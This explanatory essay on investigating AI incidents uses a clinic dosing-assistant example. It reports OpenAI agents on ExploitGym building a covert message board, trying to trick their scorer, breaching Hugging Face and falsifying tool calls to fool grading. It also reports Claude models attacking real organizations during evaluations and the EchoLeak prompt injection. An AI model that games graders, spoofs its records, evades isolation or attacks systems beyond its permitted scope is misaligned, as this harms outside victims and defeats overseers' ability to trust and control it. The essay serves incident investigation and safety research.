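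Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a test program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Some discovered they could leave messages in a software store they all used, and on the evening of July 8 one of them posted a request for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

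Many of the agents looked for clues about how the program that scored the exercises worked, so that they could trick it. The search led some of them to Hugging Face. On July 11 one agent posted a working way in, and hundreds stopped their work to join. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were looking mainly for information about the scorer, and less for stolen answers. Early on July 12 many of the runs ended abruptly, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

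About 700 agents took part. The share depends on which agents the investigator counts:

| Group counted | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | tens of thousands | at most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents active on the board during the attack | 533 | over 90% |

The first share is based on the assumption that OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents. Since 700 is more than 533, the last row presumably covers only part of the attack. Even within that group, the rate depends on when it is measured, because participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed the way in.

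All three shares can be correct at once, and each points to a different fix. Someone who sees 3.5% may look for a rare flaw in the model. If the share is over 90%, almost any agent in that position would probably have joined, so the priority is to keep agents out of that position.

### Why the 700 were not independent

An investigator can't treat these agents as 700 independent draws, because each one's context included what the others had written. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 25 as following an assignment or a division of labor and 21 as wanting to help other agents, though the researchers did not check these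 labels closely.

Agents could also restrain each other. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the way into Hugging Face. If it had not been reading the board then, the first agent might have sent the email.

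An investigator estimating the chance of another attack like this one would do better to count the whole experiment as one draw. There is more than one draw for the first step, the message board. According to OpenAI, agents had been using such boards in training since May, and Wijk and colleagues found one in use on June 26. OpenAI wiped that board on July 6 by replacing the shared software, but agents in the new runs were exchanging messages again within a day of starting. Similar agents with the same shared software therefore seem likely to build another board. The chance that a board leads to a mass attack on an outside company is much harder to estimate, because there is only one example.

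### What the impossible tasks did to the rate

An estimated 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym exercises were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness did not allow anyone to break in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and that search led them to the message board.

Impossible tasks alone were not enough to make agents likely to attack. If agents received impossible tasks in the same proportion and every attacker had one, counting only those agents would raise the overall rate about threefold, to 12% at most. That is still far from 90%, so most agents with such tasks never joined. The board, and what other agents had posted there by July 11, must explain much of the remaining difference. One agent mentioned both influences in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

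The agents that found the board had already been looking for a way to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to join an attack, which could also explain the 90%. The counts can't separate this selection effect from the influence of the board. Showing the board to randomly chosen agents, including some with solvable tasks, could separate the two, but Wijk and colleagues had no way to run that experiment on the main model.

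Anthropic has some evidence about impossible tasks. Its research model turned to real companies after the exercise shut down the machine the model was supposed to attack. Anthropic reran the exercise after telling the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the reruns started from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet it could reach was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit an impossible exercise before it attacked an outsider's machine, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

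The situation class "impossible task" should therefore be split at least once more, into tasks the agent can abandon and tasks it can't. A developer can move runs from the second group to the first without retraining the model.

### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organizations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. Four of the six runs hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

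Six in 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one run in 23,500. Anthropic chose these runs because it believed that Claude could have obtained internet access in them. Its prompts in the affected exercises told Claude that there was no access, and a misconfiguration had left a route open. Without a live route, a run can't end in an attack on an outside company, whatever the model tends to do. If $L$ is the number of runs that had one, the ratio splits into two parts:

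$$\frac{6}{141{,}006} = \frac{L}{141{,}006} \times \frac{6}{L}$$

The first part measures how often Anthropic and its evaluation partner left a route open, and the second measures how often Claude used it to attack someone. The second part is 0.1% if $L$ was 6,000 and 10% if $L$ was 60. The 0.004% figure is compatible with either, so it can't show that Claude rarely attacks real systems when it can reach them.

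Even $L$ may be too broad a denominator. Four of the attacks were on a company with almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target. SC Media reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked this company in all four runs of that evaluation. Four out of four is consistent with a true rate as low as 40%. Because all four runs had the same name overlap, we can infer little from them about exercises whose fictional target doesn't share a name with a real company.

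Anthropic later discovered that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These included the Opus 4.6 incident, which brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so the apparent rate had fallen almost 3,000-fold even though the number of known incidents had risen.

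Rates for narrower classes of situations are much higher. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the 21% for Mythos 5 in AISI's test comes from runs that had internet access by design. In a simulated exercise Anthropic built that has no solution within its stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

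The large review was still worth doing, because it found victims that no report would have revealed. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. Likewise, the clinic should not assume that the one complaint it received reflects the only failure.

METR may be able to supply the missing denominator. In September, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* (The Straits Times) adds that employees may share confidential information with METR. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR researchers had received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal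 systems for safety reviews. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by mid-October. A count of the runs with a live route, broken down by model and by whether the task was solvable, would be more useful than another search for incidents.

### Questionnaires as a situation class

Many safety tests describe a scenario in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a low rate of bad answers on such tests is weak evidence about how agents behave. An evaluator who relies on it has to assume that the model's answers match what it does once it has tools, memory and a stream of real information, and that behavior in some situations carries over to others.

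Their example is a model that learns it will be replaced tomorrow. A questionnaire states this outright, points out that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent inside a company would have to work out that it was being replaced from an email about a software update, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would list its options or ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that questionnaire answers might still predict behavior.

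Anthropic's experiments give some support to their argument. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 looked at individual tool results from its incident and judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, when the model saw the same evidence in the middle of a long task, its written reasoning treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Anthropic also asked its research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that a target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not attack a real target. In 210 of those 225, it then continued with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

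The criticism applies less to the clinic's assistant, because its hazardous output is text. If the investigator sends it a dosing question with the full system prompt and the leaflet, the reply is the behavior being studied. Asking "Would you ever recommend ten times the usual dose?" would be a questionnaire. It would only get the assistant's prediction of its own behavior, so a reassuring answer would be very little evidence of what it would actually recommend.

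The failure rate depends on which questions are sampled. A pharmacist who writes 2,000 test questions will probably spell the drug names correctly and ask about one drug at a time, whereas patients misspell brand names, paste in half a label and mention a second prescription at the end. A rate over the pharmacist's questions could entirely miss the kinds of questions where failures are concentrated, so the investigator should sample from the questions that patients actually sent, if the clinic kept them.

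## What can be concluded when the context was not logged?

The investigator could measure the 0.3% rate only because the clinic had kept everything the model received. Suppose a second patient complains of a tenfold dose and sends a screenshot of the reply, but this time the clinic has stored only the patient's last question and the assistant's answer. The investigator can send that question to the model thousands of times, but the model may originally have received much more.

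### What goes missing

Each part of the context can drop out of the record in its own way.

| Part | How the clinic could lose it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Staff edit it and keep only the latest version |
| Earlier conversation | The product shortens or drops old messages before each request, and the log doesn't show which |
| Memory | The product overwrites its stored notes about the patient |
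| Retrieved documents | The log lists a leaflet's file name but not its text on that day |
| Tool results | A tool returns live data that nobody saves |
| Settings | The clinic accepts a default temperature that the developer later changes |
| Filter decisions | The log contains only the reply that the filter let through |

Filters act after the model has written its reply, so their decisions are not part of the context, but they affect what patients receive. Suppose a filter rejects a reply and the product automatically requests another, which the patient reads instead. An investigator who doesn't know about the filter would measure the rate at which the model writes wrong doses, which could be several times the rate at which patients see them.

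Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information that could help after an incident with an agent, and match each to the causes it might reveal. They divide causes into system factors (such as training, the system prompt and the surrounding software), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the available information) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking or misreading something). They use "cognitive errors" to mean observable mistakes, without assuming that agents think like people.

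| Information | Main use |
|---|---|
| System prompts, logs from the surrounding software, system documents, change logs and other system files | Finding system factors |
| User messages, outside information and seven kinds of detail about tools, including errors and stored data | Finding contextual factors |
| Written reasoning, replies and actions, times and identifiers | Finding all three kinds of cause |
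| Settings such as version, temperature and seed; access to the model | Mainly reconstructing the incident |

Reconstructing an incident requires the model's complete inputs. For a sampled reply, this work overlaps with finding the causes. To learn whether a leaflet in the model's input caused the error, the investigator resamples with and without it. This requires the right model version and temperature, but not the original seed.

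Ezell and colleagues show why missing information matters with the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public information doesn't show whether the model mistook those instructions for the user's request or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations may require different fixes, so outsiders can't easily judge whether Microsoft's was adequate.

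### What does a screenshot support?

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that without logs, an insurer assessing a claim has little more than the customer's account. A screenshot is better evidence than an account from memory. If it is genuine, it proves that the assistant can recommend a tenfold dose in some context, which is enough to put the wrong dose on Leveson and Thomas's worst-case list.

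A screenshot of a reply doesn't show how often the model gives that reply, or in what context. An earlier message, cropped out of the image, might have asked about a dose for a horse. The person may also have tried many times. If the model gives a certain reply 0.3% of the time, someone who requests 300 answers has a 59% chance of getting it at least once, and a screenshot of it would look the same as one from a first attempt.

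An engineer at the clinic who types only the visible question into the product can make the opposite mistake and conclude from many correct doses that the error was unlikely. The patient's context may have been quite different from the one the engineer tested.

### Building candidate contexts

The second patient remembers writing earlier that day about a relative who takes 50 mg of another drug, but has since deleted the conversation. The investigator doesn't know whether the product passed those messages to the model. One way forward is to build a *candidate context* for each possibility, resample both and report the results together. With invented figures:

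| Candidate context | Wrong doses | Rate | Exact 95% interval | Expected errors at 100 questions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last question only | 4 in 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.005% to 0.05% | One every four years |
| Earlier messages and last question | 80 in 2,000 | 4% | 3.2% to 5.0% | Four a month |

More draws would narrow each interval, but they wouldn't reveal whether the model received the earlier messages. The investigator should therefore report that the propensity was about 0.02% if the model did not receive them and about 4% if it did, rather than give an average that describes neither case.

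The report should also state what evidence would settle the question. One possibility is the developer's token count for the request. If the system prompt and the last question alone account for that count, the earlier messages were probably absent. The code that controls when old messages are dropped would also help, as would records held by other companies. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that tool providers can keep their own logs.

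The clinic can block doses above the drug's maximum without narrowing the range, but it will be harder to decide whether a pharmacist must read every reply in a long conversation.

The wrong dose is also evidence about what the missing text said. Suppose that 10% of conversations with this question include earlier messages like the patient's. Out of 100,000 conversations with the question, the 10,000 with those messages would produce about 400 wrong doses, and the other 90,000 would produce about 18. About 96% of wrong doses would come from conversations with the earlier messages, so the model probably received such messages in this case too.

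This calculation is only as reliable as the 10%, which has to come from other saved conversations or from an estimate the investigator made before running the tests. Each candidate for the missing earlier messages should also have some support apart from the error rate it produces, such as the patient's recollection. Otherwise, an investigator who keeps inventing messages will eventually find one that raises the rate sharply, such as a request to repeat "take 50 mg". Since the patient won't remember the exact words, the investigator should also try several wordings of each candidate, which may produce a range of error rates instead of the single 4%.

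*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a formal version of this approach for groups of agents and robots. Every message carries its author's signature and cites the messages it responds to, which makes many gaps visible. When a message is missing, the software calculates each agent's degree of responsibility under every way of filling the gap consistent with the remaining record, then reports the lowest and highest values. If all of an agent's own messages are intact, deleting other evidence can widen that agent's range but cannot raise its lower end, so nobody can strengthen the case against an innocent agent by destroying other records.

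Du and Chen only have to consider whether each missing message was present or absent. But the clinic's missing text could have been anything, so its range covers only the possibilities the investigator thought to test. Their method also assumes that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. OpenAI's agents broke that assumption when they set up an unauthorized message board.

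### Gaps in the Hugging Face records

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of that attack, had much more than a screenshot, but they still found defects in the transcripts and the copy of the main message board that OpenAI gave them.

Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated workspaces had reset. Some transcripts stopped early, and the investigators don't know how many. The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within its time and computing limits, so the investigators estimated them. Detailed claims about which agent influenced which therefore depend partly on those estimates.

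At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. The agents wrongly believed that the program scoring their exercises would read their transcripts, and they wanted to fool it. Some found a way to replace part of the system that carried out their commands, so that a transcript would show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests of this kind. They looked for subtler falsified calls and found none, but could not rule them out.

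According to Wijk and colleagues, the technique did not let an agent see any output that was missing from its transcript. A falsified result therefore still accurately records what the model received, and an investigator could use it as context for resampling. But it can't establish what damage the agent did, because it misstates what happened on the machine.

To check how much their transcripts were missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. If they had found 91 of the messages, for example, the exact 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 96%.

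The check could not detect activity that never reached the board. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face's own datasets, although the investigators' scans suggested that these exchanges were a small share of the total.

OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way will consist largely of attackers, so it can't show what share of agents joined the attack. For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they took part in the attack.

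The clinic could run a similar check on its own log. It could take 100 replies at random from the company that delivers messages to patients' phones and look for each in the log. If five were missing, the log would lack about 5% of replies, with an exact interval of roughly 2% to 11%.

### The case against logging everything

A complete log would contain the symptoms, medicines and worries of every patient who used the assistant. If someone stole it, that would itself be a loss in Leveson and Thomas's sense. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's tasks, information about the agents becomes almost the same as information about their users. Companies or governments could then use the logs for surveillance.

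Storing text costs the clinic very little. At about 3,400 tokens a request and four bytes a token, 40,000 requests a month take up roughly half a gigabyte. Reading long logs is much more expensive. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts contained millions of tokens, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. This was mostly free to them because OpenAI supplied the credits for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The model did much of the reading and made errors that they did not notice for some time.

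A company may also worry that its logs could be used as evidence against it. Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, fear of liability has led companies to suppress investigators' findings. They want insurers to require logs as a condition of cover, and suggest that insurers require a structured investigation report before paying a major claim. They concede that few claims would be large enough to justify using the full logs, but the logs should exist for those that are.

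Chan and colleagues would address the privacy problem by collecting more data where the risk is higher and limiting who can see it. Most staff might see only totals, researchers might see records without names, and an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing an identified patient's conversation. An independent data trust could make those decisions on patients' behalf. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, and including only redacted logs in incident reports.

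Redacting a log by replacing the patient's name and age changes the context used for resampling, and a different age might well change the recommended dose. Before relying on redacted logs, the clinic could measure the rate with and without redaction on a few consenting patients' conversations.

Keeping a random 1% of conversations would protect most patients and still give the investigator a sample of ordinary questions. But the sample would have a 99% chance of missing the conversation that led to a complaint. A better compromise might be to keep every conversation for a short period, then delete all but a random sample and any that someone has reported.

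### How long do developers keep the data?

The developer may have a copy of what the clinic lost, but not for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not store the data unless the law requires it. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours.

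Developers can change their retention terms, so the investigator needs the contract that applied on the day of the incident. If the developer keeps requests for 30 days and the patient complains after three weeks, the clinic has about nine days to ask the developer to preserve the request. A zero-retention contract limits what the developer keeps, but it doesn't necessarily stop the clinic from keeping its own copy. A clinic that signs one for privacy reasons should decide separately what it needs to store.

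### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" systems. A dosing assistant could fall into this category as a medical device. The Act distinguishes a *provider*, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, from a *deployer*, which uses one. Our clinic built its assistant and runs it, so the clinic might be both.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed most of these rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later of the two new dates.

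| Duty | Who must do it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12: the system can record events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Article 19: keep the logs | Provider | Same dates |
| Article 26: monitor the system, keep the logs and pass on news of serious incidents | Deployer | Same dates |
| Article 73: report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider of a high-risk system | Less clear, as explained below |
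| Rules for general-purpose models | Developer | 2 August 2025 |

Du and Chen describe the logging obligation as already in force, but it has been postponed. Once it applies, it may still not give an investigator the whole context. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a clinic might comply without saving every retrieved leaflet. Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, require logs to be kept for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, so a clinic that relied on a developer's 30-day copy would fall short.

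Article 73 gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days in certain other cases, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, so it doesn't need to wait for the missing context. The clinic could include both candidate rates in the first report and update them if the token count was found.

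It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a new timetable that postpones sections of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, though, and the postponed sections include the rules that define them, so in practice the duty to report incidents probably has little effect before December 2027. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the amendment was final, counted incident reporting among the delayed rules.

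The reporting process may also be poorly suited to error rates. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the European Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes an incident in a single occurrence. A form based on that assumption would cover the clinic's one wrong reply, but perhaps not a 4% error rate across many conversations.

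Developers of general-purpose models have had separate obligations since August 2025, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* notes. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Its third draft, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, would have them report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyze what contributed to the harmful output. That wording allows for an incomplete reconstruction, but the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to base it on. It may also be unclear whether a report is required at all. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required one that OpenAI submitted.

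### Treating the missing log as a finding

In a CAST analysis, the investigator adds the missing messages to the list of open questions started in the first part, and must also explain why they are missing. Leveson traced the missing temperature-rate display at Moerdijk to its designers. Similarly, the investigator would trace the clinic's missing log to whoever decided to store only the last question and the reply.

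The decision not to log the context probably seemed reasonable at the time. A privacy adviser may have recommended it, an engineer may have left a default setting in place, or the managers may have believed that the developer kept a full copy. Each explanation points to a different weakness in the control structure. If the managers were wrong about the developer's copy, for instance, their process model was out of date, and the investigator should ask who read the contract and whether anyone told the managers what it said.

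The missing log may help explain why the problem continued. If the rate with earlier messages is 4%, about one patient a week could have received a tenfold dose, and nobody at the clinic could have connected those errors to the earlier messages. The missing log did not cause this wrong dose, though, because the assistant could have given the same reply if the clinic had stored everything.

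## What can be concluded when the model has changed since the incident?

Even if a clinic logs every word of the context, the developer can replace the model during the investigation. Suppose the clinic's software requests the model through an alias. Two days after the first patient's wrong dose, the investigator sends the recorded context 2,000 times and gets the six tenfold doses described earlier. On day 3, the developer points the alias at a new snapshot. On day 20, an engineer working for the clinic's insurer rebuilds the context from the log, sends it to the same alias 2,000 times, and gets no wrong doses.

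If the rate were still 0.3%, the chance of that result would be

$$0.997^{2000} \approx 0.25\%$$

This calculation treats the 0.3% as exact, but it is an estimate from only six errors. It is fairer to compare how many of those errors fell in each batch. If both batches had the same error rate, each error was equally likely to fall in either, so the chance that all six fell in the first is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. That is still fairly good evidence that something differs.

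The difference may instead come from the context the engineer rebuilt. If it left out the leaflet for the other drug, the rate would fall to 0.09% even on the old version, and 2,000 draws would then contain no errors about 17% of the time. The engineer can check by sending the investigator's saved request, unaltered, to the alias. If tenfold doses reappear at about the old rate, the rebuilt context was wrong. If they don't, something has probably changed on the developer's side. If the developer still offers the old snapshot under its own name, the engineer can also run both contexts on both versions.

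The day-20 test provides no information about the version that recommended 50 mg. Without the day-2 test, that version's error rate would be unknown, and the investigator should report it as unknown. The day-20 result of 0 in 2,000 supports only an upper limit of about 0.15% for the current version in the engineer's context, so it doesn't prove that the original error was a fluke.

### What can change behind one name

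New weights are only one possibility. The people who can see a change, and the traces it leaves, depend on where it happened.

| Change | Who can see it directly | Trace an investigator might find |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an alias | Developer | Release notes, or a version name returned with each reply |
| Routing or fallback to another model or server | Developer | A different model name in the reply, or errors that cluster in certain sessions |
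| Edited system prompt or filter | Whoever edited it | Edit history, filter logs, or a different token count |
| Lower numerical precision | Whoever runs the server | Often only a shift in the replies |
| Serving fault | Perhaps nobody at first | Odd characters, complaints, a later report by the developer |

Some of these changes have been easy to notice. Ezell and colleagues cite an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users and a system prompt edit that made xAI's Grok raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. Others are almost impossible to notice. Companies often save money by storing a model's weights at lower precision, which is called *quantization*. In the clinic's example, 5.8 points separated the scores of "5 mg" and "50 mg". If quantization narrowed the gap to 5.0, the probability of "50 mg" at temperature 1 would rise from 0.3% to about 0.67%. Unlike the small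 rounding differences between batches, this shift would be lasting, so more draws would not average it out.

Routing can produce an error rate that looks like a property of the model. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server that gives a tenfold dose 37.5% of the time, while the other servers never do. The overall rate is again 0.3%, but fixing that one server would eliminate the error.

### Three serving faults in 2025

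The 37.5% is invented, but the 0.8% comes from a real case. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year. In one of them, which began on August 5, about 0.8% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer contexts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The share was much lower for customers who used the model through Amazon's service, where it peaked at 0.18%, or Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

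The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. An investigator who takes all 2,000 draws in one session could therefore test only one server, so starting a new session for each draw is safer.

The second fault began on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

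The third fault affected the step that finds the most probable tokens before the random draw. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed another bug in a fast approximate method for ranking tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The method's behavior also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

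A fault like this would change the clinic's diagnosis. If the software had dropped "5 mg" before the draw, the assistant would have written "50 mg" at any temperature, even though the model had scored "5 mg" far higher. An investigator who later recomputed the token probabilities on working software would find 0.3% for "50 mg" and mistake the fault for an unlucky draw. If the settings should have ruled out a recorded reply, that is a good reason to ask the developer about faults on that date.

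Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. The early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company's tests missed the problem, partly because its models often recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there as a precaution.

This explanation appeared on September 17, so a clinic whose assistant gave a wrong dose on August 6 would have waited six weeks for it. If the clinic had relied on a copy of the request that the developer kept for 30 days, that copy would have been gone by then. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for these faults, has entries from September, including one on September 12 that added Opus 3 to the affected models. An investigator should therefore check the developer's status pages again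 several weeks after an incident.

### The same model in a changed product

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
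| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| New system prompt instructions limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. An investigator who took an incident from Claude Code and resampled it through the API could have used the right model and still missed the cause. Reproducing the deletion bug would have required a session that had already been idle for an hour.

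Anthropic's staff also had trouble reproducing these problems. InfoQ (2026) notes that they were using different builds of the product and that the test suite was too narrow to detect the 3% drop. Users had better evidence in their logs. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had gone from researching code before editing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms she described match it closely. Saved records of what an agent did can therefore be used to detect a change even when nobody can run the old configuration.

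### Comparing two sets of replies

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this kind, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose substantially. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the coding result. The study had checked whether each answer would run exactly as written. The June version of GPT-4 often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the answer from running even when the code inside was correct. The clinic could make a similar mistake if its error counter searched for "50 mg" and a new version wrote "50mg", because the count would fall to zero even though patients were no safer.

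Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, offer a test that doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which answers are right. It is a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of replies could plausibly come from the same distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts to both versions and counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If $\bar{s}$ is the average number of matches, the test statistic is

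$$D = \bar{s}_{\text{old, old}} + \bar{s}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{old, new}}$$

If nothing has changed, an old reply should match a new one about as well as it matches another old one, so $D$ should be close to zero. Suppose the old replies are "Take 5 mg daily" and "Take 5 mg tonight", and the new ones are "Please take 5 mg" and "Please take one tablet". If each word is a token, the two old replies match at three positions and the two new ones at two. No old reply matches a new one at any position, because "Please" moves the words after it one position later. $D$ is therefore 3 + 2 − 0 = 5.

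To test whether a value of $D$ is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can pool the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate $D$. If the real value exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on known changes, using 25 prompts, about ten replies per prompt from each version, and at most 50 tokens per reply. The test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting quantization and *watermarking*, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognize its own model's text. It also detected a small amount of further training more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often.

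They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 produced a different distribution of outputs from the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two would have failed by chance if all 31 had matched those weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

However, a later audit, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that the test's chance of detecting quantization in a smaller model was always below 20% and usually about 5%, roughly the false-alarm rate. It also found large differences between copies of the same model on different serving software. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the replies have changed, but not that the developer replaced the weights.

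An auditor with a copy of the original model can also use a test that *DiFR* (2025) attributes to Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's reply among them by how likely its tokens are under the copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The clinic can't run this test on a model whose weights are secret, but the developer could.

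Either test could easily mislead the clinic about safety. The word "Please" would count as a change, while a drop in wrong doses from 0.3% to zero would barely affect the result. Gao and colleagues note that an auditor can instead compare replies by whether they pass an automatic check. The clinic could check for a safe dose, which would test for the relevant change but again require thousands of draws.

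### Dating a change with probe prompts

The two-sample test needs replies from before the change, so the clinic has to collect them before it knows it will need them. It could send 25 fixed *probe prompts* ten times each every night and save the replies. If the replies from days 2 and 4 differ, and those from day 4 onwards match, the model changed between those two nights, whether or not the developer announced it. With short prompts, the probes would use less than 1% as many tokens as the clinic's 40,000 monthly questions.

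At a 5% false-alarm rate, nightly testing would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so the clinic should repeat the test with fresh replies after each alarm. The probes would also miss changes that affect only a few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, only about two of 250 nightly probes would have gone to the wrong server.

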